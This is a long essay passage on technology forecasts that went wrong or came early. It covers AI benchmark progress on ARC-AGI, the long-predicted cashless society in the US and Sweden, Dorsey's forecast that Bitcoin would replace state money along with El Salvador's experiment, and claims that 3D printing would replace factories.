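People also extrapolate from bad first impressions, concluding that a technology that performs badly at first always will. In 1967 Dreyfus argued that a computer-controlled arm could not reasonably be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. The MIT computer scientist Seymour Papert, in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), sarcastically called this the best of Dreyfus's arguments about robots. Robots now play table tennis against people. Dreyfus did concede, in a letter to *The New York Review of Books*, that a list of AI's failures does not prove intelligent machines impossible.

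The Global Positioning System (GPS) also made a poor start. The United States launched the first GPS satellites in 1978 to help its bombers hit their targets, but its armed forces still distrusted the system in the 1990s, and the government nearly cancelled it several times. Today GPS guides aircraft, helps synchronise the electricity grid and shows runners which side of the street they were on. Brooks uses it to illustrate the futurist Roy Amara's saying that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run.

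AI-written code has gone through the same change faster. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in January 2026 that saying language models wrote "garbage code" was entirely correct in 2023 but stopped being true in 2025 (*LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, Conffab, 2026). People who tried a coding tool in 2023 and gave it up judged it correctly, but by 2026 their opinion was out of date.

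Scores on ARC Prize's tests show how quickly a first impression can become outdated. ARC-AGI-2 consists of visual puzzles that ordinary people can solve without training. At least two members of the public solved each puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 model scored 3 percent in May 2025. By that December the best commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had reached 37.6 percent. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent, a figure from ARC Prize that Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI newsletter writer, quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

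ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, is harder. It drops the AI into small, unfamiliar games with no instructions, so that it has to work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. These were the best scores on the standard test setup, which gives every company's model the same minimal software to work with:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
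| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% |
| August | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |

The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose about sixtyfold in roughly three months after May. In May, a careful observer might have concluded that this approach to AI had reached its limit, because two new models had failed to beat the score from March. The improvement also surprised ARC Prize's researchers, who had expected that even an AI able to finish the games would need far more moves than a person, because it would have to explore more. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer moves on 96 percent of the levels than the typical player among about 500 members of the public.

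That comparison used a different setup, in which software suited to OpenAI's models preserved Astra's earlier reasoning from one request to the next. With it, Astra scored as high as 99.9 percent. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI declared the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can learn any skill a human can, based on that score. This repeats the office manager's mistake. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but not proof of AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. The run also cost $18,817. At the rates ARC Prize paid its human testers, hiring a person to play all 135 games in the collection, including those outside that run, would have cost about $2,400.

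## Cash and the prediction of a cashless society

The prediction of a cashless society dates to 1954, when engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) proposed that American banks send each other electronic messages instead of paper cheques. They argued that once the big banks kept their accounts on computers, it would be fairly simple to connect the machines and make most routine payments without paper.

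Banks had good reason to be interested in a cashless society. Somebody had to sort every cheque and carry it back to the branch that had issued it before the bank that had accepted it got its money. In the meantime, that bank paid interest on the deposit and often let the customer spend some of it. Bátiz-Lazo and colleagues quote an estimate that American banks cleared 1.5 billion cheques in 1939, 6.5 billion in 1950 and 13 billion in 1960. Growth slowed from about 14 percent a year in the 1940s to 7 percent in the 1950s, but even 7 percent a year doubles the number of cheques every decade. By 1967, handling cheques cost about $3.5 billion a year.

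### How bankers came to think it inevitable

In 1965 Thomas Watson Jr., the chief executive of IBM, told a bankers' conference that electronic transactions might "virtually eliminate the need for cash" within their lifetimes. IBM had recently launched a new line of computers and wanted banks to find more uses for them. Watson gave no reason to hurry, but John Diebold, a consultant who had popularised the word "automation" and whose firm built computer networks for banks, warned of a coming "transaction overload". He wrote that the cashless society was "no longer an option but a necessity", though he admitted to "considerable vagueness" about how it would work. George Mitchell, a governor of the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, did not sell computers, but from 1966 he gave bankers much the same warning about the cost of paper.

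In 1967 the American Bankers Association set up a Checkless Society Committee, which ran workshops for bankers across the country and encouraged manufacturers to build payment terminals for shops. By 1970 most of the industry assumed a cashless society was coming, although nobody had yet run such a system commercially or tested one on more than a trivial scale. Banks that doubted it risked looking backward. In surveys, at least 70 percent of bankers called credit cards the first step towards the cashless society.

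The phrase "cashless society" made agreement easy because it doesn't specify what will replace cash. Bankers could support the idea and still want different systems. John Reed of Citibank wanted each large bank to own a private network and charge its rivals for access, while James Brown, a banker in St Louis, wanted a shared network because he feared that banks like Citibank would otherwise absorb the small ones.

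### Visa's Entrée card

In 1975 the organisation that was about to rename itself Visa offered its member banks a debit card, Entrée, as an alternative to cash and cheques. The card took money straight from the customer's bank account and worked in every shop that accepted the organisation's credit cards, but fewer than 1 percent of the members issued it.

Bátiz-Lazo and colleagues attribute the failure to bankers' own interests. Bankers had expected electronic payment to end overdrafts, but terminals with keypads were still expensive, so Entrée customers signed a paper slip and could overdraw much as they could with a cheque. Visa also required every participating bank to accept every other bank's card, while the large banks wanted to shut out nearby competitors or charge them. Snobbery also played a part, since the bankers who ran deposits ranked the credit card department barely above pawnbrokers.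 These bankers modelled their idea of a cashless society on the cash machine, which the public now uses mainly to withdraw cash.

Believers in a cashless society could treat each such failure as a temporary setback. Visa's debit cards did eventually succeed around the world, once computer networks could transfer the money at the moment of sale.

### The dated predictions

| Made in | Forecaster | Prediction | Result |
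|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | American Management Association | Cards and terminals will almost entirely replace cash and cheques by 1980 | Wrong: cash still made up a third of American payments in 2016 |
| 1966 | George Mitchell | Cheques will disappear "probably much sooner than most of us expect", and notes and coins will have fewer and fewer uses | Wrong about cheques, right about cash, though he gave no date |
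| 1967 | Dale Reistad, American Bankers Association | A system without cheques is "nearly inevitable" by 1980, with a drastic fall in cash soon after | Wrong: banks had to deliver paper cheques to one another until a law of 2003 |
| 1970 | *Tomorrow's World*, the book of a BBC television series | The Bank of England will withdraw cash in 2008 | Wrong: Britons seem to have used slightly more cash in the financial crisis of those years |

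The BBC book also predicted a Soviet landing on Mars in 1988 and fusion power in 1996. Its forecasts of home computer terminals by 1980 and a worldwide store of computerised information by 1994 were much better. But it also predicted that the last national newspaper would close in 1990. On information technology, the book was better at predicting which new things would arrive than which old ones would disappear.

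### American payments since 2016

The best American figures come from a survey that the Federal Reserve has run every October since 2016. In 2025 the Fed asked 6,079 people to record every payment they made over three days. O'Brien and Phelps (2026) report in *2026 Findings from the Diary of Consumer Payment Choice* that cash fell from about a third of payments in 2016 to 14 percent in 2025, or about six of 47 payments a month. Cash can't be used to buy things online, so its share of in-person payments was higher, at about 20 percent.

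Much of the fall in cash use came with the pandemic. Americans still make 17 in-person payments of under $25 a month, about as many as in 2017 to 2019, but they use cash for little more than half as many of them as they did then. Cash use has been nearly flat since the pandemic. People made 6.75 cash payments a month in 2024 and 6.48 in 2025, and the head of the Federal Reserve's cash service describes the last three years as consistent in the *2026 Diary of Consumer Payment Choice* (2026).

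O'Brien and Phelps think that cash use may have reached a floor. On this view, if even a pandemic didn't persuade people to give up cash, the remaining use should shrink only slowly. They add that the floor itself may fall. The Fisher-Pry formula, which assumes complete replacement, gives a different forecast. Fitted to the figures for 2016 and 2025, it puts cash at 10 percent of payments in 2028 and 1 percent in about 2047. The survey for 2028 should help to show which forecast is right.

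One piece of evidence that cash use will stop falling at some point is a survey finding that 90 percent of Americans have no plans to stop using cash. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because someone who pays cash once a month could truthfully say the same, and the survey is partly the work of the department that supplies banks with notes. People's actual payments are better evidence. Four in five had paid with cash in the previous 30 days, more than had used a credit card (71 percent) or a debit card (67 percent). But about 70 percent of in-person cash payments came from people who prefer to pay some other way, which suggests that most people now use cash as a backup.

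The best evidence against a floor in cash use is how young people pay. Consumers under 25 made two cash payments a month in 2025, three fewer than the year before, while people aged 55 and over made ten. In 2016 cash made up about a third of payments in every age group, so this gap has opened within a decade. The one-year drop may be partly noise, since people under 25 are a small part of the sample and each reported only three days of payments. But cash has fallen to 6 percent of their payments, and if they keep their habits as they age, the national figure will move towards theirs.

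### Sweden: the forecast and the law

The share of people in Sweden who paid cash for their last purchase in a shop fell from 40 percent in 2010 to 10 percent in 2023 and 5 percent in 2025, according to the *Payments Report 2026* from the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank. The latest figures are 2 percent for Norway and 8 percent for Denmark, but cash is still the most common way to pay in shops in the euro area.

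Swedish researchers predicted much of this. Niklas Arvidsson and Jonas Hedman expected retailers to give up cash by 2023 "at the earliest", the World Economic Forum (2017) reported, and about half of the retailers they polled expected to stop taking it by 2025. With Björn Segendorf of the Riksbank, they later predicted an exact date, 24 March 2023. Hedman told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, that they had calculated when cash would fall below 7 percent of transactions. Below that share, he said, handling cash costs a shop more than the profit on its cash sales, so a rational shop should stop accepting it. The researchers defined "cashless" as cash no longer being generally accepted, even if some notes were still in circulation.

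This forecast is far better than the bankers' because it names a place, a measure and a date, but it still seems to have failed by its own measure. In the Riksbank's 2023 survey, half of the respondents said that a shop had refused their cash, but almost nine in ten members of the Swedish Trade Federation still accepted it, according to the Riksbank's *Payments Report 2024* (2024). The federation's figures leave out restaurants, hairdressers and many pharmacies, so the true share of businesses that accepted cash was probably lower. In *Old Soldiers Never Die* (2025), the forecasters, Arvidsson, Hedman and Segendorf, declare that Sweden was cash-free on 24 March 2023. That is exactly the date they predicted, and the 741 merchants they cite look very like the 750 in the original survey, so they may have relied more on the old calculation than on a new count of shops. Cash was below 7 percent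 by 2025, about two years later than predicted.

Hedman had also said that "there is nothing we can do to revert the course". Since 1 July 2026, a law described in the Riksdag's *The possibility to use cash to be improved (FiU39)* has required Swedish food shops and pharmacies with staffed tills to accept cash, with certain exceptions. It also requires banks to give consumers places to deposit cash. The law is mild, and *Läden in Schweden müssen wieder Bargeld annehmen*, a report by the Swiss broadcaster SRF from the day it took effect, says it does not amount to a real comeback for cash. Shops need not take more than 25 coins, there are no clear rules yet for punishing shops that refuse cash, and some have already announced that they will refuse it.

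### What cash does that cards do not

Cash pays a shop immediately and without involving a bank, whereas a card payment needs approval and the money arrives later. This advantage has shrunk with phone apps such as Swish, which moves money between bank accounts in seconds. In 2025, 91 percent of Swedes had used Swish within the past month. But some recent immigrants cannot use it because it requires a Swedish registration number.

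Cash also leaves no record of who bought what, whereas card companies know where their customers shop. Hedman counted the loss of privacy as a drawback of going cashless and the ease of tracing criminals as a benefit. Swedish officials are trying to keep some privacy while making criminals easier to trace. The Riksbank supports the new law but has also proposed banning cash purchases above 10,000 kronor (about €900) in shops.

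People disagree about whether cash helps in an outage. Hedman argued that it does not, because Swedish law forbids shops to sell without a till, and tills would fail along with the internet or the electricity. This argument is strong for a long power cut but weaker for a lost internet connection, which is more common. In the Riksbank's survey of businesses, 61 percent said that cash and Swish were their main solutions when their usual internet connection was down. Cards are also becoming more useful in outages. On the day the cash law took effect, Swedish shops gained more ways to take cards offline for essential goods, according to the Riksbank's *Offline card payments* (2026).

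People also save in cash, which they can do without a working bank. The average American had $364 put away at home or elsewhere in 2025, up from $306 a year earlier and more than double the 2016 figure, though below the peak of $418 in 2022. O'Brien and Phelps think the pandemic made people more cautious. In Sweden, where the worry is war, the Riksbank advises households to keep 1,000 kronor in cash per adult, enough for roughly a week's essential purchases, and to spend some cash in normal times so that the cash system keeps running.

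That last piece of advice matters because cash may not be available in an emergency if hardly anyone uses it. Cash depends on vans, sorting centres and machines, which somebody has to pay for however few people use them. In mid-2025 the company that runs Sweden's cash machines took over cash deliveries from a contractor, and up to 30 percent of the machines were out of service at times between May and September.

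### Fewer payments, more notes

While Americans were paying with cash less often, the value of dollar notes in circulation rose from $2,041 billion at the end of 2020 to $2,395 billion at the end of 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Currency in Circulation*. The value of euro notes in circulation also rose, by 2.4 percent in 2024 to €1.6 trillion. In *A Tale of Two Currencies*, Mitchell attributes the euro increase mostly to saving.

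The total value of dollar notes, a figure that defenders of cash like to cite, rose by 17 percent in five years, but consumer prices rose by more, so the notes together could buy less at the end than at the beginning. All of the growth was in the notes that people hoard. Since 2021 the value of $100 notes has risen by 12 percent, while the value of $20 notes, which people spend, has fallen by 7 percent. Most of these notes are also not in American homes. If each of about 270 million adults has $364 stored and $69 in a pocket or purse, that comes to some $117 billion, a twentieth of the total. Businesses, foreigners and people who don't tell surveys about their savings hold the rest. In Sweden the value of notes fell along with cash payments, halving between 2007 and 2017.

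### Wrong, or only early?

People who predicted a cashless society can say that cash has been replaced in two senses. It has lost most of its share of payments in Sweden and more than half of its share in the United States, and people make fewer cash payments than they did. In this sense, The Guardian (2025) called a former Riksbank deputy governor's 2018 prediction that Sweden would probably be cashless by 2025 "pretty much true", although one purchase in ten was still made in cash. But no country in these figures has abandoned cash, and opponents of the prediction can answer that it has largely lost one function, paying in shops, and kept others, such as saving and emergency use.

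The bankers who predicted a cashless society in the 1960s were wrong about the cause as well as the timing. They thought the mass of paper would force the change, but banks went on handling the paper for decades, and people stopped using cash when they found cards and phones more convenient. The timing mattered because a bank that had got rid of its cashiers by 1980 would have lost its customers to competitors. Calling the prediction merely half a century early also assumes that cash will one day disappear, which is disputed.

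The Swedish forecasters deserve more credit. They started from a decline they had measured, and the 7 percent they predicted came about two years late. But they were wrong to think that nobody could control the outcome, even though Hedman's own list of causes included several official decisions. The Riksbank had handed the distribution of cash to private companies. In 2007 the government introduced tax deductions for household services, so fewer people paid babysitters and builders in cash. Swedish shops could refuse cash only because the law put freedom of contract above legal tender, which it no longer does for food shops and pharmacies.

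## Bitcoin and the prediction that it would replace state money

Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown person or group who designed Bitcoin, published a nine-page paper about it in October 2008. *Bitcoin* (2008) describes a way for two people to pay each other online without a bank or card company. Nakamoto conceded that the existing system "works well enough for most transactions". But because banks can reverse a payment, they have to settle disputes. That costs money and makes very small payments uneconomic, and shops that fear a reversal ask customers for more information than they would otherwise need. Cash avoids these problems, but only when buyer and seller meet.

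Nakamoto's paper does not predict the end of government-issued money. Nakamoto's boldest forecast, in an August 2010 message quoted in the Bitcoin Wiki's *Scalability FAQ*, was that even the smallest payments would eventually be practical, because bandwidth and storage would seem trivial "in 5 or 10 years".

Jack Dorsey's forecast of March 2018 went much further. Dorsey ran Twitter and the payments company Square, which had just begun selling bitcoin through its app. The Times article, reproduced in Zeus News' *Bitcoin will become the world’s single currency, Twitter chief says*, reported that he expected Bitcoin to overtake the dollar in importance within a decade, or by March 2028, and people to buy everyday items with it. Critics already said that it was too slow and too expensive for that, but Dorsey thought it would overcome both problems.

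### How the network records a payment

Suppose Ana wants to send Ben some bitcoin.

1. Ana's software writes a message transferring the coins to Ben and signs it with a secret key that only she has. Anyone can check the signature against her public key.
2. The software sends the message to other computers on the network, called nodes, which pass it on. They check the signature and make sure that Ana has not already spent the same coins.
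3. Some nodes, called miners, collect new payments into a block. Each block also contains a hash of the one before it, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the data. The blocks therefore form a chain.
4. Each miner looks for a number that, when added to the block, produces a hash starting with a required number of zeros. The only way to find one is trial and error, and each extra binary zero doubles the average work.
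5. The first miner to succeed sends the block to everyone else. The other nodes check it, and the miners accept it by starting work on the next one. The winner collects some new bitcoins and any fees that the payers have offered.

If Ana later wants her money back, she has to redo the work on that block and on every block after it, while the honest miners keep adding more. Nakamoto calculated that if she controls 10 percent of the network's computing power and Ben waits for five more blocks after the one with his payment, she has less than one chance in 1,000 of succeeding. At ten minutes a block, Ben waits about an hour. If she controls 30 percent, he has to wait for 24 blocks instead of five to get the same odds, which takes a little over four hours. That wait is fine for selling a car but too long for selling a sandwich, though a café might well accept the risk of a shorter one.

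### Seven payments a second

In September 2010 Nakamoto changed the rules so that nodes would reject any block larger than one million bytes. A simple payment takes up about 250 bytes, and the network adjusts the number of zeros so that a new block appears about every ten minutes, or 600 seconds. The limit follows:

1,000,000 ÷ 250 = 4,000 payments per block

4,000 ÷ 600 ≈ 6.7 payments per second

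In 2015 Bitcoin could handle about three payments a second, rather than the roughly seven possible with 250-byte transactions, because the average transaction was larger. A change in August 2017 raised the maximum block size to as much as four million bytes, but even a full fourfold gain would allow only 27 payments a second.

Visa handled 72 billion transactions in the three months to June 2026, according to its *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), or about 9,200 a second. Its systems can process more than 65,000 a second, according to Morningstar's *Visa Inc*. At 6.7 payments a second, Bitcoin would need a year to record what Visa processes in six and a half hours.

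### What bigger blocks would cost

Nakamoto could have chosen a higher limit, and the obvious remedy is to raise it. The table shows the block size needed for different numbers of payments, at 250 bytes per payment.

| Payments a day | Block size | New data a year |
|---|---|---|
| 576,000 (the original limit) | 1 megabyte | 53 gigabytes |
| 790 million (Visa in mid-2026) | 1.4 gigabytes | 72 terabytes |
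| 14 billion (two each for 7 billion people) | 24 gigabytes | 1,300 terabytes |

The last row comes from *Lightning Network* (Poon and Dryja, 2015), a presentation by two Bitcoin developers. Nakamoto was right that bandwidth and storage would become trivial for blocks of the original size, since a phone can now store several years of them. A good home connection could also download blocks big enough for Visa's traffic, but a node that kept the full record would fill two or three of the largest hard disks every year.

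Most volunteers would then stop running nodes, leaving a few companies to check that nobody was cheating. Miners would have little reason to object, because they collect the fees from bigger blocks while everyone else pays to store them. Shortening the ten minutes between blocks would make miners waste more work on an old block before they received the latest one, which would favour those with the fastest connections.

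Bitcoin's developers have argued for years about how much this matters. If the number of nodes grows in step with the number of users, doubling the users quadruples the total work, because twice as many nodes each check twice as many payments. Critics reply that each node's owner pays for only twice as much work. Nakamoto expected the nodes to "consolidate" into a smaller number of professional server farms. As the Bitcoin Wiki points out, if Bitcoin gave up independent checking, it could grow without limit as an ordinary database like the one Visa already has.

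### The Lightning Network

Poon and Dryja proposed leaving the blocks small and keeping most payments out of them. If Ana buys a $2.50 coffee every working day, she and the café can record one transaction that locks $50 of her bitcoin in a shared account, called a payment channel. After each coffee, they both sign an updated split of the $50 but don't send it to the network. After 20 coffees, they record the final split, so the chain holds two transactions instead of 20. If one of them tries to record an out-of-date split, the other can claim the whole $50 as a penalty.

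Payments can also pass through connected channels. If Ben has a channel with the same café, Ana can pay him through the café, which cannot keep the money. Payments arrive within seconds and can be worth a tiny fraction of a cent.

Lightning therefore removes most of the limit on the number of payments, but much less of the limit on the number of users, because opening a channel still takes a transaction in a block. At the original limit of about 210 million transactions a year, opening one channel for each of the world's eight billion people would take 38 years, even if blocks contained no other transactions. Users can avoid this by letting a company run the channels and hold their bitcoin, but then they have to trust the company as they would a bank.

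### A fixed supply and a moving price

Bitcoin's rules cap the total at 21 million coins and release them on a fixed schedule. Nakamoto compared this to gold mining, but the two respond differently to price. When gold becomes more expensive, mining companies dig up more of it. A higher bitcoin price also attracts more miners, but the network then makes mining harder, so new coins arrive at the same rate as before.

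Any change in demand therefore directly changes the price. If there are 20 million coins and people want to hold $1 trillion worth of them, each coin must be worth $50,000. If people then want to hold only $800 billion, nobody can withdraw the surplus coins, so the price falls to $40,000. The supply of state money can adjust to demand, as the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, explains in *Anchoring trust in money* (2026). Commercial banks create deposits when they lend, and the central bank lends to them when tax dates or a panic suddenly increase the demand for money.

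A flexible money supply doesn't guarantee stable prices, and it can lead to hyperinflation. Supporters of Bitcoin like its supply cap because no government can print more coins. Bitcoin's price swings partly because of the cap, but also because many people buy it expecting the price to rise and sell when they change their minds.

Bitcoin's price swings are a serious problem for everyday purchases. Bitcoin peaked at nearly $20,000 in 2017 and stood at $8,965 when Dorsey made his forecast, according to Inquirer's *Twitter CEO believes bitcoin will become the global currency in 10 years*. A shop that took $20 in bitcoin at the peak and kept it had about $9 left. When the price is rising, the shop gains, but customers have a reason to spend dollars and keep their bitcoin. The problem is worse for debts, because a borrower who earns dollars and owes bitcoin owes more in dollars every time the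 price rises.

### El Salvador

El Salvador replaced its own currency with the US dollar in 2001. On 7 September 2021 it became the first country to make bitcoin legal tender as well, under a law that its legislature had passed in three hours, according to Phenomenal World (2025). President Nayib Bukele said the policy would create jobs, help people without bank accounts and make it easier for Salvadorans abroad to send money home. The law let people pay their taxes in bitcoin and required every business to accept it.

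The government also launched a phone app, Chivo Wallet, which held bitcoin and dollars and converted between them. It charged no fees and could send payments over Lightning. Everyone who downloaded it got $30 in bitcoin, nearly four days' minimum wage for a farm worker, and users got a discount on petrol. The government had taken steps to address two reasons commonly given for why people don't pay with bitcoin, that it costs too much and that nobody else accepts it.

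For *Are Cryptocurrencies Currencies?* (2022), Alvarez, Argente and Van Patten surveyed 1,800 households across El Salvador face to face in February 2022, because a phone or internet survey would have missed the people least able to use the government's Chivo app. They also traced Chivo's bitcoin transactions on the public blockchain.

| Salvadoran adults who | Share |
|---|---|
| knew about Chivo | 68% |
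| had tried to download it | just over half |
| kept using it after spending the $30 | 20% |
| kept using it to pay in bitcoin | under 10% |
| had paid taxes through it | 5% |
| had received money from abroad in bitcoin through it | 3% |

About 20 percent of firms accepted bitcoin, although the law required all of them to, and 4.9 percent of sales were in bitcoin. Of the firms that made such sales, 88 percent changed the money into dollars. Chivo users were more likely than others to be young, male and educated and to already have a bank account, so the app mostly failed to reach the people Bukele had said it would help.

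Downloads were already falling when Alvarez and colleagues did their survey. Two-fifths of them came in the first month, and there were virtually none in 2022. Five months is a short trial, and tractors also spread slowly at first, but downloads would have been rising if this were the start of an S-curve.

Salvadorans may also have been rejecting the government's app, Chivo, more than bitcoin. Chivo required personal details, and people who knew about it but hadn't tried it mostly said they preferred cash or didn't trust the system. But even people who trusted the app enough to keep using it used it mainly for dollars. They sent an average of 9.2 payments a month in dollars and 2.3 in bitcoin, and the typical user sent none in bitcoin.

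The survey only partly supports the argument about price swings. Shops got rid of their bitcoin quickly, which fits the argument. But fewer than one household in ten gave the swings as a reason for not using bitcoin, while more than half said they didn't understand it or didn't trust it.

The best argument that a bigger push might have worked is that people whose close friends and relatives all used Chivo regularly were about 30 percentage points more likely to keep using it than people who knew no regular users. The government also kept paying salaries and pensions in dollars. Paying them in bitcoin would have given far more people bitcoin, though they might have exchanged it for dollars.

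By 2024, 92 percent of Salvadorans in one survey said they did not use bitcoin for transactions, according to bne IntelliNews' *El Salvador's bitcoin dream falters despite lofty crypto hub ambitions* (2025). On 29 January 2025 the legislature voted to let shops refuse bitcoin and to stop accepting it for taxes, with 55 of the 60 deputies in favour, according to Vixio's *El Salvador Amends Bitcoin Law, Allowing Merchants To Refuse Bitcoin*. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) had made the change a condition of a $1.4 billion loan, so the vote is weaker evidence of Bitcoin's failure than the survey. Reports disagree about bitcoin's remaining legal status. El Salvador Now's *Bitcoin will no longer be mandatory in El Salvador* (2025) says deputies removed the articles that put it on a level with the dollar, while bne IntelliNews says it is no longer called a "currency" but kept a disputed status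 as legal tender.

### How many Americans pay with cryptocurrency

The United States has a longer record. The Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, has asked adults in its household survey every year since 2021 whether they used Bitcoin or any other cryptocurrency in the previous year. The latest results are in *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households in 2025* (2026).

| Share of US adults who | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
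|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bought or held it as an investment | 11% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 9% |
| bought something or made a payment with it | 2% | 2% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| sent it to friends or family | 1% | 2% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

These figures probably overstate cryptocurrency use, because the survey is online and counts anyone who paid with it even once in the year as a user. Its share of all payments must be far smaller. Among people who paid with it, the most common reason, given by 26 percent, was that the recipient preferred it. Only 7 percent said they didn't trust banks.

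Even if 2 percent were Bitcoin's share of payments in late 2025, reaching half by March 2028, as Dorsey's forecast requires, would take a k of about 1.6 in the Fisher-Pry formula. That is more than three times the speed at which detergent replaced soap. Bitcoin's share has not grown measurably since 2021.

### Savings and stablecoins

Supporters reply, with some reason, that Bitcoin has succeeded as a store of value, a place for people to keep their savings. A bitcoin cost $8,965 on the day of Dorsey's forecast and more than $100,000 in January 2025. Even while El Salvador's government was conceding to the IMF, it signalled that it would keep buying bitcoin for its reserves, according to The Paypers' *El Salvador amends Bitcoin law ahead of important vote*.

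But accepting this reply means giving up the original prediction. Dorsey expected people to buy everyday items with bitcoin, and a good investment, such as a house or a share in Visa, can be useless for that. Bitcoin has not replaced state money for saving either. Crypto markets fell heavily in late 2025 and early 2026, so bitcoin is a risky place to keep next month's rent. Its owners usually measure its performance in dollars.

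Their other reply is that stablecoins have grown fast. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer tries to keep at a fixed value, usually one dollar, by holding assets such as government debt and bank deposits. This addresses the price swings, and people can send the tokens on public blockchains at any hour. The BIS put the total in circulation at about $320 billion at the end of May 2026, roughly an eighth of the value of all dollar notes. People moved an estimated $28 trillion in stablecoins in 2025.

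The $28 trillion in stablecoin transfers equals less than three working weeks of traffic on the largest American interbank payment systems, and it includes transfers between wallets with the same owner. On average, each token moved roughly a hundred times in the year, which fits the BIS's finding that people use stablecoins mainly to trade other crypto assets. The BIS represents central banks and has an interest in making private money look small, but the comparison with interbank payments uses public figures.

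Stablecoins also lack much of what Nakamoto wanted. Their holders have to trust the issuer, and issuers have frozen tokens held at particular addresses. Most stablecoins circulate on blockchains other than Bitcoin's, such as Ethereum and Tron, so their growth is little evidence about Bitcoin's prospects.

Stablecoins do not compete with state money as such. Dollar tokens make up 99.4 percent of the value of stablecoins backed by state currencies. Their holders have a private company's promise to pay dollars, much as bank customers do, but usually without deposit insurance. *The impact of stablecoins on the international monetary and financial system* (BIS, 2026) concludes that stablecoins will probably strengthen the leading currencies at first. The currencies most at risk are those of countries with high inflation, where people already try to save in dollars and phones now make this easier.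 In those countries, stablecoins could help the dollar replace the local currency, as it did in El Salvador in 2001.

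## 3D printing and the prediction that it would replace factories

Before a 3D printer builds an object, software divides the digital design into thin horizontal slices. The printer makes the lowest slice first, then adds the others one at a time on top of it. Most home printers melt a plastic thread and draw each layer with it. Industrial machines may instead harden a liquid resin with a laser or fuse plastic or metal powder. Manufacturers call all these methods additive manufacturing because the machine adds material, whereas a drill or a lathe removes it.

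Injection moulding is the main established way to make plastic parts. A toolmaker cuts a hollow mould in the shape of the part, and a machine forces melted plastic into it, waits for the plastic to harden and pushes the part out. Preparing a mould takes two to six days, according to *An economic analysis comparing the cost feasibility of replacing injection molding processes* (Franchetti and Kress, 2016). A printer needs no mould, so a company can have its first part within hours and can change the design by editing a file. Somebody still has to decide which way up to print the part, add supports under anything that overhangs, and often smooth the surface afterwards.

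### Predictions from 2012 to 2017

The Economist's *The third industrial revolution* (April 2012) ranked the digitisation of manufacturing with the cotton mill and Henry Ford's assembly line. The magazine's special report that year described a move "away from mass manufacturing and towards much more individualised production" and said this could bring some factory jobs back to rich countries. One of its examples, quoted in 3D Printing Reviews' *3D Printing at the heart of a Third Industrial Revolution?* (2012), was an engineer in a desert who lacks a tool, downloads the design and prints it.

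Others expected people to manufacture goods at home. Dezeen's *3D printing is "bringing the factory back to the individual"* (2012) took its title from Bre Pettis, the head of the printer company MakerBot, who launched a $2,200 desktop machine in London in October 2012. In July 2013 Joshua Pearce, a researcher quoted by Michigan Technological University (2013), said that 3D printing was "ready for showtime" for the average American consumer. A year later Avi Reichental, the chief executive of 3D Systems, then the largest 3D printing company, told a New York conference that the right question was which room of the house the printer would be in. *Question Isn't IF 3D Printing Will be in All Homes* reports that he answered "In 2 or 3 years" when asked when homes would have machines like his company's best, which cost up to $1 million.

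The Dutch bank ING (2017) calculated that if investment in 3D printers kept growing at its current rate, printers would make half of all manufactured goods in 2060. Almost a quarter of world trade would disappear, because countries would print goods instead of importing them. If investment doubled every five years, printers would make half of all manufactured goods by 2040, and two-fifths of world trade would disappear. Both scenarios assumed that fast printers would make mass production with 3D printing economical. Raoul Leering, who wrote the report, called it a "warning" to the industries affected, according to Global Trade Review's *3D printing could wipe out 40% of world trade by 2040*.

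Some forecasters were sceptical at the time. In *3D printing is a revolution*, the consulting firm Deloitte predicted for 2015 that there would be no "factory in every home" and that the real revolution would be in business. In May 2013 the research firm Lux also expected home printers to play only a marginal role, according to 3D Printing Journal's *AM market forecasts from 12 years ago*.

### The break-even run

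Suppose a mould costs M, and each part made with it then costs m in plastic, labour and machine time. If a company makes N parts, each one costs M/N + m. A printed part costs p, however many the company makes. The two costs are equal when

M/N + m = p, which gives N = M/(p − m).

The break-even run, N, is the number of parts at which printing and moulding cost the same. Printing is cheaper only for runs shorter than this. If the mould costs $20,000, each moulded part $0.50 and each printed part $5.50, the break-even run is 20,000 ÷ (5.50 − 0.50) = 4,000 parts.

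| Parts made | Cost of each moulded part | Cost of each printed part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20,000.50 | $5.50 |
| 100 | $200.50 | $5.50 |
| 1,000 | $20.50 | $5.50 |
| 4,000 | $5.50 | $5.50 |
| 100,000 | $0.70 | $5.50 |
| 1,000,000 | $0.52 | $5.50 |

As printing gets cheaper, the break-even run grows slowly at first and then very quickly. It is 8,000 parts if the cost of printing a part falls to $3, 40,000 if it falls to $1, and 200,000 if it falls to $0.60. Printing would be cheaper at every volume, and so could make moulding obsolete, only if printing a part cost no more than moulding one with a mould that is already paid for.

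The price of plastic alone makes it hard for 3D printers to replace factories. Franchetti and Kress put it at about $28 a kilogram for printer thread and $1.50 for the raw pellets used in moulding machines. A 100-gram part would therefore use $2.80 of plastic in a printer and $0.15 in a mould, even if the printer were free and ran unattended. The price of printer plastic has fallen and could fall further, so the gap could narrow.

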